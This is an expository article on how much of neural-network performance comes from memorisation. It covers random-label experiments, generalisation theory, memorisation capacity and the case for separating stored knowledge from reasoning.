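# Memorisation capacity as an explanation of neural network performance, and the case for separating memory from reasoning

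## The question and the terms it needs

Memorisation, in machine learning, is the storage of information about particular training examples that a model could not infer from the rest of the training data. Generalisation is correct performance on examples that were not in the training data. Neural networks do both, and researchers disagree about how much of the performance of current systems, especially language models, comes from memorisation. Some of them also want to move stored knowledge out of the network and into a separate memory, so that the network can specialise in reasoning.

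Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of France, and the model answers "Paris". That answer can't be worked out from the question, so it must come from something the model retained in training. The user then asks a puzzle: "Every wumpus is a zumpus. No zumpus is cold. Fae is a wumpus. Is Fae cold?" The model answers "no". In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) used a computer to generate similar puzzles with invented nouns, so that a model would have "nothing to retrieve from".

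Naming the capital of France depends almost entirely on storage. Solving the puzzle depends on it less, although the model must still have learned from its training text what "every" and "no" do in a sentence. It can learn this from countless other sentences, whereas text about other countries would not reveal the capital of France.

### Parameters, training and error

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. An image classifier turns the pixels of a picture into a label; a language model turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training needs a set of examples and a loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the right one. Gradient descent works out, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all the parameters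 a little way downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope in each parameter and η for the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples and repeats the step many times. The procedure does not separate rules from facts. An update that makes "Paris" more probable after "the capital of France is" changes the same parameters as an update that improves the grammar.

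Training error is the share of training examples that a trained network gets wrong, and test error is the same share for examples held back from training. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The trained network correctly classified all of the training images and 89.05% of the test images, so its training error was zero and its test error was about 11%.

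Overfitting happens when a closer fit to the training data makes performance on new data worse. In the textbook example, a curve that passes through every point of a noisy scatter misses new points that a simpler curve would have come close to. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* recounts that classical learning theory led people to expect overfitting in any model able to memorise arbitrary data. Deep networks contradicted that expectation. The essay describes "benign overfitting", in which a network stores the oddities of individual examples but uses the general pattern everywhere else.

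Memorisation differs from overfitting. In *SoK*, a survey of the subject, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) point out that the gap between training and test error is an average, so it cannot identify any one memorised example. They also cite evidence that memorising particular examples can improve performance on new ones.

### Inside a language model

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability that a model produces a given passage is a product, one factor per token. For a prompt p and a continuation y of ℓ tokens, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write it, in slightly fuller notation, as

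$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

Perplexity is the product raised to the power −1/ℓ, which puts it on a scale that does not depend on length. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 10 means it was as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among ten tokens. Lower is better, but a low perplexity can come from good grammar, sound inference or having stored the passage, and the cause cannot be identified from the perplexity alone.

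Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for every earlier token and mixes in their contents by those weights. This is how the model connects the "Fae" at the end of the puzzle to "Fae is a wumpus". The feed-forward part then processes each position separately through a few large matrices. In the original design, it holds about two-thirds of a layer's parameters, which is one reason researchers look for stored facts there.

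A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel feed-forward parts, called "experts", and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has about 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for any one token. Storage capacity can therefore grow much faster than the computation per token.

Information can also reach a model from outside its parameters. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) distinguishes parametric memory, held in the weights; working memory, the text currently in the model's context window; and external memory. Parametric knowledge means the facts that a model can produce from its parameters alone. An external store is a collection of text or facts outside the network whose entries people can read, edit and delete. Retrieval means fetching entries from that store while the model produces its answer. In a closed-book test,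 the model has only its parameters to draw on, while in an open-book test the prompt includes a source text. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, compared knowledge in the weights to "a hazy recollection" of something read a year ago, and text in the context window to working memory, in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

### Three meanings of memorisation

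Much of the dispute comes from using one word for three findings.

One sense of memorisation is the fitting of arbitrary labels. If experimenters randomly replace the labels in a training set, no pattern connects inputs to labels, so a network that still reproduces the labels must have stored them. Zhang and colleagues found that standard networks do this easily, which shows what a network can do under artificial conditions. *Reason to Rote* (2025) uses the same method on a smaller scale. It mixes a small portion of wrong answers into training sets of four-digit additions and two-step questions about relations, so that stored errors stand out from correct general answers.

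Label memorisation, which concerns ordinary data, occurs when a model gets a training label right only because that example was in the training set. The definition comes from the theorist Vitaly Feldman. As Usynin and colleagues explain it, one trains the model repeatedly with the example and repeatedly without it, and the difference in performance on that example is the degree of memorisation. A typical photograph of a cat scores near zero because the model can learn to label it correctly from the other cat photographs.

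Feldman's measure gives an odd result for the capital of France. The fact appears in thousands of documents, so removing one changes nothing, and by this measure the model has not memorised any of them. In the everyday sense, however, it has memorised the fact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They describe the fact as a specific piece of stored information that is also general, in that it does not depend on any particular wording. "Parametric knowledge" is therefore the safer term for such facts.

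The remaining sense applies to text. Cooper and colleagues distinguish encoding a training passage, where the model gives it an unusually high probability, from extracting it, which means making the model reproduce it. Extraction alone can mislead. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a target sentence, and its inventors demonstrated it on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take. Cooper and colleagues repeated this with Llama 2 13B, then succeeded just as well with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

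Their remedy is to compare the results with those for similar text from outside the training data. OLMo 2 32B reproduced the ten-token endings of unseen Wikipedia passages about 24% as often as those of passages it had trained on, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just predictability. The comparison can also reveal memorisation that no one would observe in normal use. For Llama 3.1 70B and fifty-token passages from books, the probability threshold for claiming memorisation fell as low as 10⁻²⁷. That is still an average of about 0.29 per token, but nobody could draw enough samples to see the model produce such a passage.

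Storing text also differs from storing facts. Models very often learn a fact without being able to recite any document that contained it, according to *FictionalQA* (2025). The number of passages a model can recite is therefore a poor measure of how many facts it holds.

### A definition of reasoning that a test can apply

A correct answer does not show how a model reached it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematics word problem. A model that has seen three such problems may need real work to solve it, while a model that has seen ten thousand may only need to complete a familiar pattern, even though the question is worded identically.

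Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search through intermediate concepts, in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what has come up so far. They conclude that evaluators should judge the written steps as well as the answer. This definition has much to recommend it, but it is hard to apply when the steps happen inside the network. A definition that makes fewer assumptions is that reasoning means deriving an answer from information given or recalled. Evaluators can measure this with tasks whose answers the model cannot simply recall.

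One can check whether a task meets that condition. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer questions from logical deduction benchmarks with the premises withheld. On LogiQA 2.0, which draws on Chinese civil-service examinations, it got 52.1% right, where guessing would give 25%. On FOLIO, another human-written set, it got 40.0%, against 33.3% for guessing. Prior knowledge evidently accounts for some of the scores on those tests. On *JustLogic*'s own computer-generated questions, GPT-4 got 33.7%, which is practically chance.

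Passing this check rules out recall but not every shortcut. Chen and colleagues report that a rule exploiting two quirks of their question format, with no reasoning, scores 79.6%, above the 73.0% average of their 18 human participants. A score in the high seventies on this test is therefore little evidence of reasoning, though the rule alone cannot explain GPT-5.5's 88.8%.

Other studies guard against recall in different ways. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses puzzles from linguistics olympiads, where the solver infers the rules of a language from a few examples. It deletes examples to record which questions depend on them. Saparov and He translated each step the model wrote back into formal logic and checked it. Across their 48 experiments on GPT-3 and its relatives, the share of correct answers tracked the share of valid proofs fairly well, as long as they allowed skipped steps. So in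 a well-controlled puzzle, the answer can be a fair guide to how the model reached it.

### The argument in five steps

Karpathy summarised the case for separation when speaking to Patel. In this view, training on internet text does two unrelated things: it fills the network with knowledge, and it builds the circuits that make the network intelligent. Researchers should find ways to remove much of the knowledge and keep the "cognitive core". Karpathy offered this as a research direction, not a finding. The full argument has five steps, each of which needs its own evidence and can fail independently.

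1. Networks can store arbitrary data. The random-label experiments support this directly for image classifiers. It would fail for a given network and data set if the data exceeded the network's capacity, the most information about its training data that it can store, usually given in bits per parameter.

2. Trained on real data, networks do store much of it. This does not follow from the ability to store noise, because real data contain patterns that make storage unnecessary. *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization* argues from experiments that networks learn a simple rule that fits the data where one is available, and that fitting noise takes more capacity. Size matters too. Patel estimated in the interview that the parameters of Llama 3 70B amount to 0.07 bits for each token of its training text, far too little to hold most of that text word for word.

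3. The storage causes part of the measured performance. Stored material could simply lie idle, as a memorised labelling mistake usually does. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tested for a contribution by taking questions about Wikipedia passages and replacing the real people, places and numbers with invented ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacement, all nine models did worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Yet only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers were the old real-world ones. Familiarity helped, but seldom because the models were copying out a remembered answer.

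4. Storage and reasoning can be pulled apart. They might share the same machinery, and *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) treats the matter as open. Merullo and colleagues removed from a model's weights the components most active in reciting memorised text. Closed-book recall of facts got worse and logical reasoning largely survived, as the argument would predict, but arithmetic suffered along with the facts. There is entanglement in the other direction too: *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that writing out intermediate steps brings up stored facts that a model otherwise practically never produces, partly because recalling related facts leads on to the right one.

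5. Stored knowledge should therefore move to a separate memory. This is a judgement about engineering, and it could be wrong even if everything before it is right, since a lookup takes time, can return the wrong entry, and requires the model to recognise what it needs to look up. *Co-LMLM* (2026) puts the idea into practice by moving facts to an external index during training itself. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports strong mathematics results from a compact model with limited factual coverage and suggests pairing such a core with an outside source of facts, though the model does not yet have one.

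## What happens when networks are trained on random labels

The first step of the argument, that networks can store arbitrary data, rests mainly on experiments that Zhang and colleagues released in 2016. By then, deep networks already dominated image-recognition contests, often with far more parameters than training images.

### The experiment

The design comes from randomisation tests in statistics: one destroys the relationship between inputs and labels and runs the same procedure again. Zhang and colleagues did this with the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR10 and with ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 in a thousand classes. They compared six versions of the data:

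- true labels, with nothing changed
- partly corrupted labels, where each image has a fixed probability of getting a random class
- random labels for every image
- shuffled pixels, with one rearrangement applied to all images, training and test alike
- random pixels, with a different rearrangement for each image
- Gaussian pixels, where noise with the same mean and variance takes the place of the photographs

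They drew the random labels once and kept them fixed, so a network met the same arbitrary answer every time it came back to an image. They also left the training settings as they were for the true labels, including the schedule for the step size. These are the accuracies without any regularisers, the optional additions to training that discourage overfitting:

| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
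|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The small Inception network, which has 1,649,402 parameters, was trained once on true labels and once on random ones. It got every training label right both times, but its accuracy on test images was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, where guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, the larger network learned 95.20% of more than a million random labels without any tuning. A random label carries about 3.3 bits when there are ten classes and about ten bits when there are a thousand, so the networks had to store only a modest amount of information per image. The test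 does not require them to retain the images themselves.

Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling, but then fell quickly. Networks also fitted the noise images, and the loss started falling sooner on these than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of object do, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

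Zhang and colleagues tested whether regularisers keep networks from memorising real data by switching three of them on and off: data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of each image; weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero; and dropout, which disables random parts of the network at each step. On CIFAR10, random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. The gain on ImageNet was larger, from 59.80% to 77.84%, and came mostly from augmentation, but even the accuracy without regularisers was far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularisers also did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still learned 91.18% of them, although the small AlexNet failed to learn them under weight decay. Zhang and colleagues did not use augmentation in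 the random-label runs, and this turned out to matter.

### Why the classical guarantee becomes empty

Learning theory had a standard explanation of generalisation. If a model can fit only a limited range of patterns, and it fits the training data anyway, it has probably found a real pattern. Rademacher complexity makes "limited range" precise, and its definition is almost a description of the random-label test. For a problem with two classes, written +1 and −1, it is

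$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big(\sigma_1 h(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_n h(x_n)\big)\Big]$$

Here 𝓗 is the set of all functions that the network can compute under some setting of its parameters, and each σᵢ is a coin flip, +1 or −1, for the training input xᵢ. The product σᵢh(xᵢ) is +1 where the function matches the flip and −1 otherwise. The maximum picks the function that best matches the flips, and the expectation 𝔼 averages over many rounds of flipping. The score is about 0 for a set containing a single function and 1 for a set that contains a perfect match for every possible round.

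This number enters a guarantee about new data. In the form given by Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{H}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where R(h) is the error rate on new data and R̂(h) the error rate on the n training examples. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.018. If the complexity were 0.05, a network with no training errors would be wrong on fewer than 7% of new cases. A network that can fit any labels has a complexity of about 1, and the guarantee is then that its error rate is at most 1.018. No error rate exceeds 1, so every network meets that condition, including one that guesses.

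Other classical measures fail in similar ways. For the same reason, the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a model can label in every possible way, is too large to be useful. Uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can shift when one example changes, doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish the two runs.

The random-label runs rule out one defence of the theory, that gradient descent reaches only a small and simple part of what the network could represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why. If the reachable functions were simple, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels and training error would have been high, but the networks did fit them.

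None of this refutes the classical theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theorems state when a model has a guarantee that holds for any distribution of data, and that a model can do well on photographs without one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise concludes only that bounds based solely on the architecture are usually too weak.

Nor is noise-fitting peculiar to neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduced the CIFAR10 pattern with a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that predicts from similarity to the training points. It fitted noisy labels perfectly and still generalised reasonably well. Wilson argues that theorists already had a suitable bound:

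$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

P(h) is a weight assigned to each function before seeing the data, for instance a high weight to functions with a short description. The bound now depends on the function that training found, not on the size of 𝓗. A rough calculation shows how this separates the two runs. Any description of a function that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs about 166,000 bits. This puts the square root above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, as expected for random labels. If a function that fits the true labels could be compressed to 10,000 bits, the bound would put its error rate at about 26% or less.

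Sterkenburg and colleagues distrust such appeals to the simplicity of a single function, because a function's description length depends on the language used to describe it. Wilson's inequality is a theorem, so it holds despite that objection. But it is informative only if the chosen weights happen to favour the functions that training finds, and it does not explain why training on photographs should find compressible functions.

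### Equal capacity, different results

Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network on real labels and on random ones, changing only the labels. Both runs used the same architecture and number of parameters and reached perfect training accuracy, but test accuracy differed by 76 points. Capacity therefore can't by itself explain the network's success on real data. The result also counts against inferring that a network able to memorise its whole training set probably succeeds by memorising it.

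When only some of the labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted every training set perfectly, but test error climbed steadily towards the 90% expected from guessing as the share of random labels grew. So at intermediate levels of corruption, the networks were both storing the wrong labels and using the pattern in the remaining ones.

The gap between training and test accuracy gives a rough figure for how much of the real data the network memorised. Label memorisation, as defined earlier, is how much including an example in training changes the model's accuracy on that example. Leaving an image out turns it into a test image, so label memorisation averaged over the whole training set equals this gap. The gap is about 14 percentage points for true labels and 90 for random ones. By this measure, Inception memorised some of CIFAR10 but would have classified most of the images correctly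 without training on them.

So the experiment establishes only the first step of the argument, and only for image classifiers of this size. A construction in the same paper, a two-layer network that can represent any labelling of its training set, also shows only what is possible. Other experiments are needed to measure how much networks store of ordinary data and whether storing it helps.

### Networks learn shared patterns before noise

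Zhang and colleagues mostly compared networks at the end of training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) accepted their finding but disputed what it suggests about real data, and examined how networks behave during training.

They trained a small network for a single pass over handwritten digits, starting from 100 different random settings, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 digits. With the real data, the network classified many digits correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. When noise replaced the images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict. If the network learns a common pattern, some examples should be easier than others because they fit the pattern better, but there is no reason to expect this if it stores examples one by one.

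Arpit and colleagues got a more direct result by randomising the labels of between 20% and 80% of the training examples. Accuracy on clean validation data peaked while the network was still getting many of its training labels wrong, then declined as the network fitted the noise. Dropout considerably slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real images. This qualifies the earlier finding that regularisers don't prevent memorisation, since they can still delay it.

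This is evidence about the order in which networks learn patterns and memorise examples. It doesn't show that networks avoid memorising real data. After learning the patterns, a network can still memorise the examples they don't cover, and the networks that reached 100% training accuracy presumably did.

Why would the patterns come first? Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, derives an answer from the update rule. The gradient for a batch is the sum of the gradients for its examples. Suppose that training can improve the network's answer on example a in two equally good ways, one useful only for a and one that also helps example b, and that the same holds for b. The sum is then

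$$g = g_{a} + 2\,g_{ab} + g_{b}$$

and the shared direction, g_ab, is twice as strong as either private one. To a first approximation, the loss falls in proportion to the squared length of the total gradient. If m examples all pull the same way, that squared length grows as m². If their gradients are at right angles, it grows only as m. A thousand examples in full agreement would thus start to reduce the loss a thousand times as fast as a thousand unrelated ones. Real examples lie somewhere in between.

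Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, give a toy case small enough to work by hand. A linear model with six weights, all starting at zero, is trained on four examples, and a fifth is held back. Each example has one feature that no other example has. In the "real" data set, every example also has a sixth feature, which always matches the label. In the "random" data set, the sixth feature is always zero.

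On the real set, each training example raises its own private weight and all four raise the sixth, shared weight, so the shared weight grows four times as fast. The model fits the data once a private weight and the shared weight add up to 1, when the private weight is 0.2 and the shared weight is 0.8. It then predicts −0.8 for the held-back example, whose correct answer is −1. On the random set, each private weight has to grow to 1, and the prediction for the held-back example is 0. Private weights of 1 and a shared weight of 0 would also fit the real data perfectly, but gradient descent doesn't reach that solution because the faster-growing shared weight supplies 0.8 of the required 1.

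Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, obtained exact results for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear steps between them. They split the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with a strength s. A pattern of strength s takes hold at about the time

$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{\varepsilon}-1\right)$$

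where τ is the inverse of the step size and ε the small strength that every pattern has at the start. Doubling a pattern's strength roughly halves the wait. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains how this applies to noise: memorising random labels spreads the same total signal over many weak patterns, and the network learns each of them slowly.

Experiments on non-linear networks are consistent with this. Chatterjee trained a network on handwritten digits with 25% to 100% of the labels scrambled. It eventually fitted all the labels, but when only some were scrambled, it learned the correctly labelled digits faster. According to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), the label-dependent part of the gradient practically vanishes at the start of training for images with scrambled labels, while correctly labelled images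 reinforce one another.

Gradient descent may be only part of the explanation. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) analyses a procedure that involves no training and that nobody could run in practice, which is to choose parameters uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the data. If a small network of width w and depth d would explain the data, then a large one of width W and depth D can imitate it under an enormous number of parameter settings. These far outnumber the settings that fit the training data but fail on other data, and the error rate of a random choice shrinks roughly as wdWD/n. The proof doesn't apply to random labels, because no small network explains them. Both accounts therefore attribute the difference between Zhang and colleagues' two runs to the data.

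### What a network that only memorises does elsewhere

A network trained on random labels might work like a lookup table, returning the label of the stored image closest to the new one. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested a version of this idea by training 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR10 with the same random labels, varying only the starting parameters. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, they grew more confident during training but also disagreed more, and their predictions for a given image were spread evenly over the ten classes. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on test images. The networks trained on random labels would also have agreed if they had all looked up the nearest training image using the same measure of distance.

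Fitting random labels determines a network's answers only on the examples it has memorised. Its answers on new inputs depend on its initial weights, so agreement on those inputs between networks with different initial weights is a sign of learned structure.

Attri and Guth also asked how many passes through the data a network needs. If it stored each pair of image and label independently, the number shouldn't depend on how many other pairs there are. In fact it fell as the data set grew, even when both images and labels were noise. The passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy on n examples followed

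$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

with a at about 10 for true labels, 35 for random labels and 29 for random pixels. For random labels, this works out at roughly 59 passes with 3,125 images and 36 with 50,000. Attri and Guth take it as a sign that arbitrary associations help one another, and leave the mechanism open.

A fixed warm-up may be a simpler explanation. Multiplying through by n gives the total number of presentations, an + b, which looks like a constant number per image plus a fixed number to get started. The fitted b was nearly the same for all three kinds of data, around 75,000 presentations or some 700 parameter updates, as one would expect if every network needed a similar warm-up regardless of the data. Each setting also had only a single run, and Arpit and colleagues had found the reverse in their fully connected networks, where more examples meant more passes, especially with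 noise in the data. Whether stored items help or hinder one another probably depends on how close the network is to its capacity. In Attri and Guth's experiments, random labels required progressively wider networks as the data set grew, and random pixels were more demanding still.

### Random labels with altered copies of each image

Almost all practical image training uses augmentation, but Zhang and colleagues left it out of their random-label runs. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) included it in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*. They gave every CIFAR10 photograph a random label and trained on cropped, flipped, recoloured and blended copies, each of which kept the original photograph's label. Their network had a large encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and a small projector, which turns those features into a label.

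The network still learned the random labels perfectly. To find out what the encoder had learned, Anagnostidis and colleagues discarded the projector and classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar features.

| Training of the encoder (ResNet18, CIFAR10) | Accuracy from nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| None (random starting parameters) | 40.6% |
| Random labels, no augmentation | 12.4% |
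| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels, no augmentation | 83.6% |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3% |

Without augmentation, memorising random labels made the features far worse than those of an untrained network. With augmentation, the encoder learned features far more useful than an untrained network's, even though it was trained without true labels. These features still fell well short of those learned from true labels with augmentation. When Anagnostidis and colleagues probed the network layer by layer, they found the random labels only in the projector, and the encoder had hardly adapted to them.

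They explain this by the network's limited capacity. A network can store 50,000 labels, but augmentation produces a practically endless supply of different images, too many to store individually. When they gave each altered copy its own random label, fitting became harder as the number of copies grew, and eventually impossible in the training time allowed. When the copies share a label, the network can still succeed by learning to treat them as the same image. That means ignoring position, colour and other incidental properties, and features that ignore these are good for recognising objects. Neither the loss nor the features improved for some 3,000 passes through the data, then both improved rapidly.

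The memorisation was "benign" only in a limited sense. The complete network, including the projector, was still useless on test images, and the 76.2% depends on bringing the true labels back in for the comparison. The useful signal came from the augmentations, which encode human knowledge of which changes leave an object the same. The result is relevant to the argument for separating memory from reasoning because one network kept arbitrary associations in its last layers and general features in the others. But the setup was artificial, with images and random labels, and facts and inference may not divide as neatly in a language model.

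### Measuring memorisation during ordinary training

Random-label tests replace the task one wants to study, but Becker and colleagues found a way to run both together. Each training image keeps its true label and also receives a random one. A small extra output layer, the random label prediction head, is trained to predict the random label from the network's internal features. The main network still trains only on the true labels, so the head can succeed only if ordinary training has made the features specific to individual images.

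For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the head got about 70% of the random labels right by the end, with 100,000 possible labels. It failed when attached to the same network before any training, and it did much better on later layers than on early ones. Becker and colleagues show that a larger head recovers more, so the 70% is not an absolute measure of stored information. The head's accuracy also reflects how distinct the training images are in the network's features, and those features might also distinguish images the network has never seen.

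Becker and colleagues also used the head in reverse, penalising the main network whenever the head succeeded. This made the features less specific to single images. On ImageNet, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. The gain disappeared when they reshuffled the random labels at every pass, leaving nothing to memorise, which suggests that it came from reduced memorisation. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, even a mild penalty lowered test accuracy and left training accuracy unchanged. A second architecture gave the same result on CIFAR-100, so the cause seems to be the data.

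Becker and colleagues propose that the penalty's effect depends on how well the training set covers each class. With plenty of examples, a network that can't memorise has to rely on what the class really has in common. With few, the features the examples share may be coincidental, and comparing a new image with individual remembered ones works better. When they tested this by training on fractions of ImageNet, the penalty improved test accuracy only for large fractions. In a version of ImageNet with deliberately uneven classes, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, which fits the theory that rare cases require memorisation. Part of the harm on CIFAR-100 arises because its test set contains near-copies of training images, which reward memorisation directly. The penalty did less damage once other photographs had replaced them.

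Suppressing memorisation in one layer also tended to move it to others. A penalty on the last of the transformer's twelve layers made the features in layers 2 to 6 more specific to individual images. Penalising all twelve layers removed the effect that the heads could detect, but test accuracy no longer improved.

Across the images of CIFAR-100, the head's results had a correlation of only 0.08 with label memorisation. An image's label-memorisation score is high when the network could not have learned its label from the other training images. The head succeeds when the features single an image out, whether or not the network needed to do that to label it correctly. Two nearly identical photographs of an unusual object would both get low label-memorisation scores even if the network had stored them both, because it could have learned the label from either one, as with the documents that name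 the capital of France.

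## How much information a network can store

A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels must hold at least as much information as those labels contain. The random-label experiments therefore give a lower bound on its capacity, but they don't show how much more it could store. Theorists have tried to find this limit by constructing networks mathematically, and experimenters by training networks on random data until they can store no more.

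### A network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues published a short proof alongside their experiments. Take n different inputs, each a list of d numbers, and attach any target value to each. A two-layer network with 2n + d adjustable numbers can then match every target exactly. Its hidden layer consists of n ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

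$$c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\max(a\cdot x-b_j,\;0)$$

The list a holds d weights, which all the units share. Each unit also has its own threshold bⱼ and its own output weight wⱼ. The proof chooses these numbers in three steps:

1. Project the inputs onto a line. The product a·x turns each input into a single number, z. Almost any choice of a gives different inputs different values of z, which puts them in an order from z₁, the smallest, to zₙ.
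2. Interleave the thresholds, so that b₁ < z₁ < b₂ < z₂ and so on. Unit 1 is then active for every input, unit 2 for every input except the first, and unit n only for the last.
3. Solve for the output weights one at a time. Only unit 1 responds to the first input, so the first target fixes w₁. The second input brings in only one new unknown, w₂, and so on down the line.

Suppose three inputs land at 1, 2 and 3 and have the targets 4, 7 and 1. With thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the first input gives 0.5w₁ = 4, so w₁ is 8. The second gives 1.5 × 8 + 0.5w₂ = 7, so w₂ is −10. The third gives 2.5 × 8 − 1.5 × 10 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ is −8. The equations form a triangular system with no zeros on the diagonal, so they have a solution for any targets.

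Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR10 images to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, so d is 2,352 and the construction needs 102,352 parameters. Their Inception network had sixteen times as many.

Other constructions need fewer hidden units. Eric Baum proved in 1988 that n/d are enough if the labels have two values and the inputs have no special alignment, a result that Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues cite in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020). Each unit has d input weights, so the network uses about n weights to store n one-bit labels, or one bit per weight. Four times as many ReLU units can fit arbitrary real-valued targets, but Bubeck and colleagues show that the weights in these constructions are far larger than necessary.

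In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) reduced the number of parameters needed to memorise N examples to roughly √N, provided that no two inputs lie too close together. Known limits on what networks can represent rule out a much smaller number. Their network is 12 units wide but very deep. It first projects the inputs onto a line, then divides the line into about √N stretches with about √N inputs in each. For each stretch, it stores one very large whole number whose digits list the positions of the inputs, and another whose digits list their labels. The later layers read these numbers a few digits at a time until they reach the matching position, then output the corresponding label.

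This works only because each weight can have about √N bits. Vardi and colleagues prove that weights this long are necessary and, more generally, that a network with N^(1−ε) parameters needs about N^ε bits in each. The total is about N bits either way, so their construction stores the same information in fewer, longer numbers. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to capacity unless the number of bits in each is also known.

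A network with P parameters of b bits each has 2^(bP) possible settings, so it can't store more than bP bits. Ordinary training uses 16 or 32 bits per parameter. The classic random-label test needed far less than this, since the CIFAR10 labels contain 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bit for each of the Inception network's 1.65 million parameters.

### Measuring capacity through compression

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that limit training can use in small transformers by treating each model as a compression program. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, can encode a text in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives the text. A model that has stored a passage gives it a high probability, so the passage's code is short.

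A short code could also come from a good grasp of the language. Morris and colleagues therefore split a model's information about its training data into two parts. Unintended memorisation is information about the particular data set, and generalisation is information about the process that produced it. Their example is a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can do arithmetic would predict the answer without having seen the text, so a high probability isn't enough to show that the model memorised the text.

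To separate the two, they bring in a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the data. If the trained model gives a text x probability p(x) and the reference gives it r(x), the estimate of unintended memorisation is

$$m(x)=\log_2\frac{\max\{p(x),\,r(x)\}}{r(x)}$$

If the reference needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 60, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. With ordinary text, this number depends on the choice of reference, because a better reference needs fewer bits to encode the passage, so fewer bits count as memorised.

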